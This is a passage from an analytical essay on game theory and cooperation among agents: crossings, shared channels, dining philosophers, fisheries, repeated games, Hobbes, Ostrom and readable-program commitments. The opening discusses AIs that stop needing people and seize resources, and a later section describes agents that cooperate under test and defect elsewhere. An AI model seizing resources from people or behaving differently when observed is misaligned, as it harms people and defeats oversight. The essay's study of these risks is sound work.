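The main weakness is that Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, AI's growing independence. New tasks for people might keep appearing, so trade could keep working. The writer Matthew Barnett has also argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get all it wanted elsewhere might leave people alone, but replies that an AI with open-ended goals would compete with them for land and energy, and could outbid them without violence. That seems right for open-ended goals, but if an AI's goals could be satisfied, its care for people would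 not have to be close to perfect.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to change the incentives by law. Saklakov cites them for the view that several actors without some means of building trust tend to fall into a prisoner's dilemma and fight. As Mohseni reports their proposal, AI systems would get the right to make contracts and own property, so that people and AIs could trade repeatedly to the benefit of both. An AI that expected valuable future trade would then have something to lose by attacking. If trade with people is worth 2 a year to an AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent, all its future trade is worth 40 today, and it would not give that up to seize goods worth 30.

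By the same arithmetic, if the AI learns to do most things for itself and trade brings only 1 a year, the stream is worth 20 and the AI gains more by seizing. Mohseni raises this objection, and Salib and Goldstein themselves exclude the most capable systems from their argument because they "may simply not need anything from humans". Legal rights also need someone to enforce them, and an AI that doubted whether people would honour its contracts would have little reason to keep the peace. An AI with property rights can also use the factories and computers it owns to become stronger. Rights that give it a reason to keep the peace now could therefore lead people into Ethelred's trap later, unless its gains from trade grow at least as fast as its ability to do without trade.

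## Theory: how agents with equal claims collide over scarce resources

Agents can ruin a resource for one another even when none of them fears attack. Suppose two delivery robots reach a crossing that only one can use at a time. A robot that enters alone gains 2, and a robot that yields gets 0. If both enter, they crash and each loses 8. Each robot knows these payoffs and knows that the other means no harm. But they are playing a version of chicken, and neither has a better claim to go first.

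If one robot enters with probability q, the other gets 2(1 − q) − 8q on average by entering and 0 by yielding. Two robots that behave alike can't always enter or always yield in equilibrium, because each would do better by switching. They must therefore choose at random, which makes sense only if entering and yielding are equally good on average. Setting 2(1 − q) − 8q equal to 0 gives q = 0.2.

The robots then crash in 4 per cent of meetings, one robot gets across in 32 per cent, and no robot crosses in the remaining 64 per cent. Losses from crashes exactly cancel the gains from successful crossings, so the average gain is zero, the same as if the crossing were closed.

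More dangerous crashes would make the robots more careful but no better off. If each robot lost 98 in a crash, each would enter 2 per cent of the time. They would crash in only one meeting in 2,500, but nobody would cross in 96 per cent of meetings, and the average gain would still be zero. With the original, smaller loss, a designer who controlled both robots could make each enter 10 per cent of the time. Each would then gain an average of 0.1 per meeting, the most possible when both enter independently with the same probability. But if the robots had different owners, one owner could reprogram its robot to enter every time. That robot's average gain would rise to 1, and the other would lose an average of 0.8 per meeting.

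A rule that alternates the right of way gives each robot an average of 1 per meeting. Neither robot has a reason to break the rule, since it gains 2 by going when it has the right of way and loses 8 by going when it doesn't. But the robots must agree about whose turn it is. If one loses count, they crash at one meeting and both wait at the next until someone corrects the count. Each then loses an average of 4 per meeting, which is much worse than having no rule. A traffic light that both robots can see avoids the problem.

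### Many agents on one channel

Computers that share a radio channel face a similar choice. Time is divided into short slots, and if two computers transmit in the same slot, neither message gets through. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) points out that with two identical computers, the game resembles chicken. Engineers have studied the version with many computers since the ALOHA satellite work of the 1970s. *Contention Resolution Against an Adversarial Scheduler* (2026) describes it as a problem of cooperation, in which agents must avoid both overusing the channel, which causes collisions, and underusing it, which leaves it idle. Programs that share memory or a cloud service have the same problem.

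If each of N agents transmits in a given slot with probability 1/N, the chance that a particular agent transmits while the others stay silent is (1/N)(1 − 1/N)^(N−1). Any of the N agents could be the one transmitting alone, so the chance that exactly one message gets through is N times this, or (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

| Agents | One message gets through | Silence | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
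| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Suppose N agents share a channel, and a message gets through only when exactly one of them transmits in a time slot. If they all transmit independently with the same probability, the best probability is 1/N, and the share of slots that carry a message approaches about 37 per cent as N grows. Ten agents that each transmit 20 per cent of the time get a message through in 27 per cent of slots, and at 50 per cent they succeed in only 1 per cent. If the agents always have something to send, taking turns in a fixed order would use every slot.

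Each agent nevertheless has a reason to transmit more often. If one of the ten transmits in every slot while the others keep to 10 per cent, its success rate rises from about 4 per cent to 39 per cent, and nobody else gets anything through. If transmitting carries no penalty, the others lose nothing by doing the same. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) proves that the agents are in equilibrium exactly when at least one of them always transmits. In one such equilibrium, a single agent always transmits and the rest stay silent. The paper treats a different one as the most likely, in which every agent always transmits and no message gets through.

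*Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) considers two remedies. An operator can charge agents according to how often they transmit, or install a device that changes their throughput on the same basis. Suppose that ten agents value each successful message at 1. If nine of them each transmit a tenth of the time, a fee of about 0.39 per attempt makes the remaining agent indifferent between transmitting and waiting. The agents gain nothing on balance, just as at the crossing, but their losses here are fees that the operator can share out afterwards rather than damage from a crash.

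Guaranteed shares may work better than fees. *The 802.11 MAC protocol leads to inefficient equilibria* uses a game-theoretic model to show that Wi-Fi's rules for sharing a channel can lead self-interested senders to use it inefficiently. Guaranteeing each sender a long-term share of channel time corrects this, because no sender can then enlarge its share by crowding out the others.

### Why identical agents get stuck

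The robots and computers described so far choose at random, but many programs always do the same thing in the same circumstances. Suppose two identical robots meet at a doorway, and each follows the considerate rule of waiting while the other waits. Both wait forever. If they are programmed to go after ten seconds, both go and collide. Making them more considerate doesn't help, because whatever makes one robot give way makes the other give way too.

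In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found a general form of this difficulty. Identical processes in a ring have to choose one leader by exchanging messages with their neighbours. James Aspnes explains the proof in *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes. All the processes start in the same state, so in the first round they send the same messages, receive the same messages and enter the same new state. This repeats in every round, so if one process declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

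The best-known example is computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs the chopsticks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the left chopstick and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats, a situation programmers call a deadlock.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no rule can guarantee that somebody eats if the dining philosophers are identical, start in the same state, never choose at random and have no central coordinator. They imagine the philosophers moving in turn round the table, each taking one small step per round. If the philosophers all begin a round in the same state, they also end it in the same state. One philosopher could then eat only if the neighbours ate too, which is impossible because neighbours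 share chopsticks.

Hobbes called people equal because they are about equally dangerous, but the philosophers get stuck because of a different kind of equality: they follow the same rule in the same situation. A strong robot and a weak one would get stuck in the doorway too if their program ignored strength.

Small differences can be enough to break the tie. Aspnes gives the example of processes in a line that can tell left from right. Each can work out its distance from the left end, and no two distances are the same. In *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Boldi, Shammah and colleagues identify exactly which networks of identical processors can choose a leader without randomness. They also show that where this is impossible, all the processors can discover that fact, so they could at least stop trying and ask for help. Copies of one language model seldom stay identical for long, because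 they usually choose words partly at random and receive different instructions. But they may still share a habit that makes ties frequent, such as always offering to wait.

### Randomness, labels and priority

Two robots at a doorway can break a tie by each flipping a coin and claiming the doorway only on heads. They remain tied if the coins match, which happens half the time, so the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. No fixed number of rounds makes success certain. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, report the same limitation for their random methods of choosing a leader, which may run forever but have a finite average running time.

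Computer networks often use binary exponential backoff, in which, after every collision, a computer doubles the range from which it draws a random waiting time. After a first collision, two computers choose between two slots and collide again half the time. They then choose among four slots and then eight, so the chance of three more collisions in a row is 1 in 64. The doubling also helps when many computers are competing and none has a count of the others.

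Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers each choose left or right at random, wait for the chopstick on that side and pick it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first one down and chooses again. Lehmann and Rabin proved that this procedure deadlocks with probability zero, even if an adversary who can see every past choice decides who moves next. Progress may be slow, though. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* cites a proof by Lynch, Saias and Segala that, if no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for a chance to act, somebody eats within 13 units with a probability of at least 1/8. Under that guarantee, the chance that nobody has eaten after 130 units could still be as high as 26 per cent.

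A method that avoids deadlock can still be unfair. Lehmann and Rabin show that an adversary can order the philosophers' moves so that one eats and all the others starve. Their "courteous" version fixes this by having neighbours signal when they are hungry and record which of them ate last. A philosopher doesn't take the shared chopstick if the neighbour is hungry and has waited longer since eating. With probability one, every hungry philosopher then eventually eats. But both versions depend on the round table. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that they fail in more general layouts and proposes a method based on random priorities instead.

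Agents can settle ties without relying on chance if each has a different number and all agree that the lowest number always goes first. However, the agent with the highest number may never get a turn. Chandy and Misra, in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, argue that a fair method has to distinguish between agents without always favouring the same one. For example, an agent could give way to whoever asked first and use the numbers only when two requests have the same timestamp.

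Chandy and Misra's own method rotates priority and uses no randomness. Suppose philosopher p has priority over q, and q over r. After p eats, it drops behind the other two, so the order becomes q, r, p. After q eats, it becomes r, p, q. The philosophers track priority by whether their forks are clean or dirty. Eating makes a fork dirty. A philosopher who isn't eating must clean a dirty fork and hand it over on request, but may keep a clean fork until after the next meal. Chandy and Misra prove that every hungry philosopher eats. All the philosophers follow the same rules, but somebody has to place the forks unequally at the start so that priority doesn't run in a circle. Agents can thus have equal rights over time even though one of them must come first at any given moment.

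### The commons as a slow collision

Boats that overfish a shared lake gradually reduce one another's catch. Suppose ten boats share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. After each season, the remaining stock grows by 25%, up to that limit. If the lake starts full and the boats catch 20 tonnes in total, the remaining 80 grow back to 100, so each boat can catch 2 tonnes a season indefinitely.

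Suppose each boat catches 3 tonnes a season instead. The stock at the start of each season falls from 100 tonnes to 87.5, then 71.9, 52.3 and 27.9, and the boats empty the lake in the fifth season. By then each has caught 14.8 tonnes. If every boat caught 2 tonnes a season, each would pass that total in the eighth season and could keep fishing.

A boat that catches an extra tonne leaves the lake 1.25 tonnes short next season. If all ten boats cut their catch equally to make up the shortage, each gives up 0.125 tonnes, including the boat that gained the tonne. A single owner of the lake would lose all 1.25 tonnes and so would have a reason to leave the fish in the water.

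Long quotes the economist Mancur Olson's claim that self-interested people won't serve their group's interest unless the group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them. The lake example partly supports this. With two boats, each would bear 0.625 tonnes of the loss, which gives it more reason to hold back, but the loss is still smaller than the tonne it gains. A small group would need some further advantage to show restraint, such as being able to see what everyone catches.

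Taking turns doesn't solve this problem, because it decides who fishes first and not how much they catch. A limit of 2 tonnes per boat would save the lake, but a boat that exceeded it would come home with more fish. The limit therefore needs monitoring and some later penalty for cheating, whereas the rule at the crossing doesn't, because a robot that breaks it crashes straight away.

### Choosing a social law

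*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies how designers can fix rules like these before the agents start work. It considers a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a Stanford building, with members of the department each programming their own. One person could in principle plan every movement, but nobody controlled all the robots, and each new arrival would mean reprogramming the rest. The robots could instead negotiate or call a central controller whenever two met, but in a busy building they might have to do so at every step. If every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate or call a controller.

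A ban on all movement would also prevent collisions, so a good law has to let agents reach their goals too. Shoham and Tennenholtz have the designer list the states agents may need to move between, such as the places where robots collect and deliver goods. They call a law "useful" if, for every pair of these states, an agent has a permitted plan that is sure to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. In a corridor with no law, a robot that drives forward may meet another head-on, so its plan isn't guaranteed to work. A keep-right rule makes the plan reliable, whereas a ban on movement rules it out. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer actions, so the designer has to balance the two.

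Shoham and Tennenholtz measured how much several laws lengthen robots' trips on a square grid. Under their first law, every robot follows one fixed winding route through all the squares. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but they have no choices left to make and their trips can be long. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot that wants to reach the square just behind it may have to travel 9,999 steps.

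A second law gives the robots much more freedom but requires them to detect others nearby. It lays out one-way streets in alternating directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority, which breaks the tie that would otherwise trap identical robots. Separate rules govern turning, waiting and moving within the blocks between the streets. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take a robot alone t steps takes roughly t plus twice the width of the grid. A trip as long as the grid is wide therefore takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone. Long trips use almost no extra energy, because a robot can switch off while it waits. However, a robot with nothing to do may have to keep moving so that it doesn't block the others.

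When there are many more robots, Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a stricter law that requires them all to follow a common circuit. Each robot can reach any single goal in at most the time it takes to cross the grid four times, but a robot with several goals may need several circuits. This suggests that agents in more crowded environments have to give up more freedom to stay out of one another's way.

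Finding a useful law can also be hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is hard because a plan for reaching one goal may work only if the law bans an action that another plan needs. It becomes manageable if, for instance, each agent consists of a few nearly independent parts and only a few laws affect each part. The designer has to solve it only once, unless the agents or their abilities change.

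Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest choosing a useful law that imposes as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change. On the shared channel, fixed turns are a heavy constraint when agents rarely have anything to send. Suppose ten agents each have a message in 1 per cent of slots. With fixed turns, a message waits four or five slots on average, and most turns go unused. If the agents instead send messages immediately, about 91 per cent get through at the first attempt. Fixed turns are more useful when the channel is busy.

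All these laws are designed for agents that obey them. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do, and Tennenholtz (1998) warns that when different designers build the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. Whether a law is rational to follow can depend on how much the offender loses in a collision. At the crossing, a robot that enters out of turn gains 2 if the other robot is absent and loses 8 if it is there, so cheating loses on average if the other turns up more than a fifth of the time. On a channel where an agent loses nothing by sending, it can send in every slot that belongs to someone else. Its message gets through whenever the owner is silent, and if the owner sends too, only the owner loses by the collision.

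## Theory: when cooperation is stable

Cooperation is stable when no agent can do better by abandoning it alone. Some rules, such as taking turns at a crossing, mostly enforce themselves, but rules for sharing a radio channel or a fishing lake need other support. Agents may follow these rules because they trust one another, expect to meet again, would be punished by an authority for cheating, or can read one another's programs before they act.

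### Trust

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who is at least 50 per cent sure that the neighbour will keep the peace does best to keep it too, even without being threatened.

Larger groups need much more trust to cooperate. Suppose eight agents work on one job and need one another's files. Each agent can release its files when it has finished with them, or hoard them. An agent that releases gets 4 if all the others release too, and 0 if even one of them hoards. An agent that hoards gets 3 if all the others release, and 1 otherwise. Releasing is worthwhile if the chance that all seven others release is at least 1/2. If they decide independently and each releases with probability p, then p⁷ must be at least 1/2, so p must be at least about 91 per cent. In a group of 100, p must be at least about 99.3 per cent.

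Designers can lower this figure by making the job more robust. If the job can still succeed with one hoarder among the other seven agents, and the payoffs stay the same, 77 per cent is enough.

The calculation also changes if the agents don't decide independently. Eight copies of a program that always acted alike would all release or all hoard, so 50 per cent would be enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that systems built on the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. It also lists correlated failure as a risk, since similar systems can all go wrong at once.

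Trust can remedy suspicion, but its main weakness is that it doesn't curb the greed that leads agents to exhaust a shared stock. It also doesn't settle who goes first when agents collide. Trust can be hard to establish too, because friendly messages may carry no information, and if every agent hoards, the group never learns that most of them would have preferred to release what they held.

### Meeting again

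Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate out of self-interest if they expect to play it again. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 if the agent is impatient or the game might end. Suppose that both agents cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, lasting cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 4, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if:

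3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3

The defector gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every round after that. If δ is just the chance that the two agents meet again, cooperation is stable when that chance is at least one in three.

Defecting forever is still an equilibrium, so repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will either retaliate as described or defect from the start. When δ is 0.5, the agent needs to see at least a 1 in 2 chance that its partner is a retaliator before it cooperates. When δ is 0.9, a 1 in 18 chance is enough, because the agent loses little from being cheated once compared with what it gains from a long partnership.

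Repetition can restrain agents that would arm out of fear as well as those that would arm for gain. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) repeats Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game infinitely. In each period, two states decide whether to build nuclear weapons. If either builds, both build from then on, except for pacifist states, which find weapons so costly that they never build. Balsgaard proves that if states give the next period a weight above 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which states that would arm only out of fear never arm first. Even some states that would gain by arming alone hold back, because they don't want to start an arms race.

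Repeated choice can make a large difference. In one example, the private costs of building are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a lone builder gains 0.2, and a state that falls behind loses 0.8. If the states choose only once, half of them build, and 25 per cent of pairs stay unarmed. If they choose repeatedly and δ is 0.9, Balsgaard's formula implies that only 6 per cent build at the start, and 88 per cent of pairs stay unarmed for good.

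Pacifists have opposite effects in the two versions. If their share rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the share of unarmed pairs rises from 25 to 44 per cent in the single game but falls from 88 to 80 per cent in the repeated one, because aggressive states can more often arm without provoking a response. In the model, a larger share of pacifists also comes with a smaller loss from falling behind, which makes arming less attractive. The share of unarmed pairs falls in the repeated game only because the lack of retaliation has a larger effect.

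Balsgaard uses the model to explain why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. The model depends on the victim being able to retaliate in the next period. If the burglar shoots first, the homeowner cannot retaliate, so repetition offers little protection against a strike that disables its victim.

### Mistakes, strangers and last rounds

Permanent retaliation works badly when agents make mistakes. If each of two agents defects by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, the first accident comes after about ten rounds on average and ends cooperation for good. In a group of ten, an error rate of 1 per cent per agent has about the same effect.

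A milder rule is tit-for-tat, under which an agent cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. But after one accidental defection, two such agents take turns punishing each other and average 2 per round instead of 3. Their long-run average is 2 however rare accidents are, because only another accident can end the cycle. They do better if they sometimes overlook a defection. Against an agent that overlooks a share g of defections, a constant defector averages 4g + (1 − g) per round. This is less than the 3 it would get from cooperating as long as g is below 2/3, so agents can overlook many defections without making constant defection worthwhile.

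An agent that changes partners every round can cheat each of them once, unless future partners find out. Suppose they learn of its cheating with probability r, and refuse to cooperate with it if they do. By cheating, the agent gains 1 now and loses 2rδ/(1 − δ) later, so cooperation requires r to be at least 1/2 when δ is 0.5, and at least 1/18 when δ is 0.9.

For software, r may be close to zero, because an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and restart it under a new name. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose unique identifiers for AI agents, so that reputation systems like those of online marketplaces can work. A registration fee could also help, because a cheat that changed its name would have to pay again. When δ is 0.9, a fee of a little over 1 would cancel the cheat's gain, but the fee would also keep out some honest newcomers.

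Cooperation seems impossible when both agents know which round is the last. In round ten of ten, neither agent can gain later from cooperating now, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. Each ends up with a total of 10 instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had always cooperated.

This conclusion holds only if each agent is completely certain how the other reasons. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will either always defect or cooperate until betrayed. Over ten rounds, cooperating until the last round is worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 1 in 19. Over two rounds, the chance must be at least 1 in 3, so a known ending harms cooperation most when it is close.

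Repeated interaction mainly helps by curbing the greed that leads agents to exhaust a shared resource. It can also reduce suspicion if no single strike is decisive. Robots that meet repeatedly at a crossing can take turns, though they still need to agree on who goes first. Repetition works less well in large groups. For example, if boats respond to one cheat by overfishing the lake, they punish every honest crew too.

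### Hobbes's Foole

Hobbes discusses the temptation to cheat in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*. He imagines a "Foole" who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice, and asks why he shouldn't break a promise when breaking it would benefit him. The question is hardest when the other side has already done its part, since the Foole can no longer claim to be acting out of fear.

Hobbes answers first that we should judge a decision by what the person could reasonably expect, so a betrayal that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. His second answer is that nobody survives the state of nature without allies. If a man breaks promises whenever it suits him, others will accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on that.

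This is a version of the argument from repetition, and it has the same limits. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.9, an agent that loses its partners loses 18 in future payoffs. A betrayal that gains 1 is foolish if the chance of exposure is greater than 1 in 18, but a Foole who is confident of secrecy can go ahead. A betrayal that gains 20 is worthwhile even if exposure is certain. Hobbes considers the greatest prize, a kingdom, and replies that the attempt will probably fail and that success would teach others to try the same. That may be true of most rebels, but it is a claim about their chances and doesn't show that rebellion is in itself against reason.

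The reply may work better for some software than for people. If partners know that a thousand agents run the same program, they can infer from one agent's betrayal what the others would do in the same situation, and the owner may lose a thousand partnerships for the gain from one betrayal. The reply works less well for an agent that its owner will delete after a single task.

### The sovereign's fines

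Hobbes did not rely on his reply to the Foole, since he thought that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If the sovereign catches a defector with probability q and imposes a fine f, the average fine for defecting is qf, and defecting is no longer profitable once qf is at least as large as the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 1 whatever the neighbour does. A sovereign that catches one defector in five must set a fine of at least 5, and one that catches one in twenty needs at least 20.

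Large fines let the sovereign monitor less carefully, but only up to the amount an agent can lose. For an agent with only 3 to lose, a fine of 5 is no worse than a fine of 3, so the sovereign would have to catch at least a third of defectors. A software agent may have nothing to lose, so it matters whether its owner has to pay. Hammond and colleagues describe the law on accountability for harms by AI agents as underdeveloped.

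Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. If the sovereign mistakenly fines 5 per cent of cooperators, an agent that cooperates still risks a fine, so it gains less by not cheating. To deter cheating as before, the fine must rise from 5 to about 6.7, and an agent that never cheats then pays an average of 0.33 per round.

A sovereign can secure cooperation more easily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agents expect an average penalty of 0.5 for defecting. In the stag hunt, this halves the trust they need to cooperate, from 50 to 25 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting still brings 0.5 more than cooperating, so they still defect. If agents in a stag hunt expect a penalty above 1, they have no reason to defect, whatever they think the others will do. Even a bluffing sovereign could then maintain cooperation as long as agents believed the threat, because none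 would gain by testing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents would gain by testing the threat and would soon discover the bluff.

A sovereign can deal with all three failures by assigning the right of way at a crossing, assuring frightened agents that others will keep the peace, and limiting the catch from a lake. Hammond and colleagues give an example of exhaustion in which an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Since trust between diners wouldn't help here, the remedy would be a deposit on each booking.

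### The enforcer as a danger

But the sovereign can use its power for its own benefit. The agents get 3 each per round under its protection and 1 each without it, so it can take up to 2 from each per round and leave them no worse off than in a state of war. If it takes 2.5, they would be better off without it, but by then they may be unable to remove it. John Locke raised this objection in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), where he compared people who accept an absolute ruler to people who protect themselves against polecats and foxes but let lions devour them.

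Hobbes accepted that sovereigns could do harm but thought civil war was worse, and that dividing power would bring the war back. In a research agenda on cooperation between advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation says that a single dominant actor would seem at first to make conflict less likely, at least once it is dominant. The foundation adds that this may be too simple, since scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest. Before an actor becomes dominant, its rise can also provoke a preventive war.

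The objection is strongest against an enforcer that nobody can overrule or leave. It is much weaker against a company that runs an online marketplace for software agents, because courts can overrule the company and owners can take their agents elsewhere if it charges too much or punishes unfairly.

### Order without a sovereign

Other writers deny that cooperation needs a sovereign. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won both. The book also describes the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often avoided killing. No authority enforced these truces, and the commanders on both sides wanted the fighting to continue.

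The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that users often manage such resources better than a distant official, because they know more about the resource and about who is cheating. In the successful cases, users took part in making the rules, and the monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. Small first penalties make sense when accusations are sometimes wrong, because they do little harm to an innocent person.

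A supporter of Hobbes can ask who will do the punishing. In the lake with ten boats, one boat's extra tonne reduces the group's later catch by 1.25 tonnes, or 0.125 tonnes per boat. If stopping the cheat takes time worth 0.2 tonnes, a crew that does it alone loses more than it saves, although the group saves about six times that amount. Axelrod later suggested that groups could also punish members who fail to punish, but someone would have to give up time or catch to do that too.

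Ostrom's cases show how a good rule can let users monitor one another with almost no extra effort. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day. Taking turns settled collisions and also provided monitoring, because a fisher who found another boat on his spot knew at once that someone had broken the rule, and had his own day's catch to defend.

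Hammond and colleagues cite research on "silly rules", which don't directly affect anyone's payoffs. Such rules can make a group more robust, because agents can see whether others follow them and learn whether the group enforces rules at all before risking anything important.

Decentralised sanctions seem to work best when the same agents meet often, can see what the others do and can recognise one another. A central enforcer is more useful among strangers. Most of the communities Ostrom studied lived under governments that protected them from outsiders and at least tolerated their rules, so her evidence doesn't quite refute Hobbes. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the government must run each commons itself.

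Researchers are developing both approaches for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues divide the methods into "top down" ones, in which a designer rewards or penalises the agents, and "bottom up" ones, in which the agents do the same to one another. In "opponent-shaping", an agent chooses its actions for their effect on what the others learn. When their report appeared in February 2025, these methods had worked only for fairly simple learning programs. Nobody had really transferred them to language-model agents, or to real settings with the means to monitor and reward agents.

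Both approaches need someone to observe what the agents do. The same report proposes cryptographic methods that could prove which program an agent ran without exposing its owner's private data. Such proof would also make it harder for an owner to advertise a well-behaved agent and run a different one.

### Commitments that others can read

Some conflicts continue only because neither side can commit to a peaceful settlement. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes two countries that dispute a territory and agree on their chances in a war. Instead of fighting, they could let a simulated lottery with the same odds pick the winner. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 10, an immediate war gave A an average of 6 and B an average of 2, while the lottery would give them 7 and 3. But if A loses the lottery, it gets nothing by accepting the result and an average of 6 by fighting, so the lottery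 is useful only if both countries can commit to the result.

A program can serve as such a commitment if the other side can read it and knows that it will run. This can produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, without future meetings or a sovereign. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, starts with the simplest example, CliqueBot, which reads the opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. An owner who replaces one of them with a program that defects gets 1, instead of the 4 that a player in the ordinary game gets by defecting against a cooperator, because the remaining CliqueBot reads the new code and defects too.

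CliqueBot is too strict, since a single extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. FairBot's decision depends on the opponent's behaviour instead. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself.

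Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". It can be proved from the two programs' code that if this statement has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate in turn, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

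A search through all possible proofs might never end, so a practical FairBot has to stop at some maximum proof length. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists the size of that limit as an open problem, so nobody yet knows how much computation this kind of cooperation would need.

Programs can also simulate each other before choosing. If both always did this, the simulations would never end, so each program sometimes cooperates without simulating. If it does so 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does, two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 levels of simulation on average. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 4 in 5 per cent of meetings and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, which is far below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

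Some decision theorists think that very similar agents have a reason to cooperate even if they can't read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the other agent makes the same choice as this one with probability s. An agent that cooperates then gets 3s on average, and one that defects gets 4 − 3s, so cooperating looks better if s is above 2/3. Critics reply that the choice doesn't cause the other agent to do anything, and that defecting adds 1 to the payoff whatever the other agent does. Readable programs avoid this dispute because the opponent's action does depend on which program an owner submits.

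### Partial transparency

Agents can seldom read each other's complete code. They may know only which company built the other agent, or how it answered some test questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. In its model, a program receives a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total is high enough. A program with a caution of 0.8, for example, requires a total of 80 per cent.

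They tested this with eight simple programs in the same prisoner's dilemma as above, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. When the information came from opponents' observed behaviour and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. They also simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. All populations reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it.

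More cautious programs need more transparency. With a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 when the information came from behaviour and 0.07 when it came from code similarity. With a caution of 1, only full transparency was enough.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unsolved mathematical question about the length of certain proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption about that question, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The finding that more information made cooperation easier seems more robust than the exact thresholds. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the programs know, so agents may still need some reason to expect cooperation from one another.

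The content of the information matters as much as its amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Test questions therefore help only if an agent can't tell a test from a real encounter. Otherwise, its owner can make it cooperate in tests and defect everywhere else.

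Commitments that other agents can read can remove both suspicion and the temptation to cheat in a single meeting. They could also limit exhaustion if every boat on the lake ran a program that the others could inspect. They help less with collisions, because two agents running the same program who meet at a doorway can learn from each other's code only that they will do the same thing.

In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both drivers therefore have reason to do it first, and if both do, they crash. The Effective Altruism Foundation calls this a commitment race and notes that transparency can help prevent such commitments or encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver has more reason to throw away the wheel if the other driver can see it.

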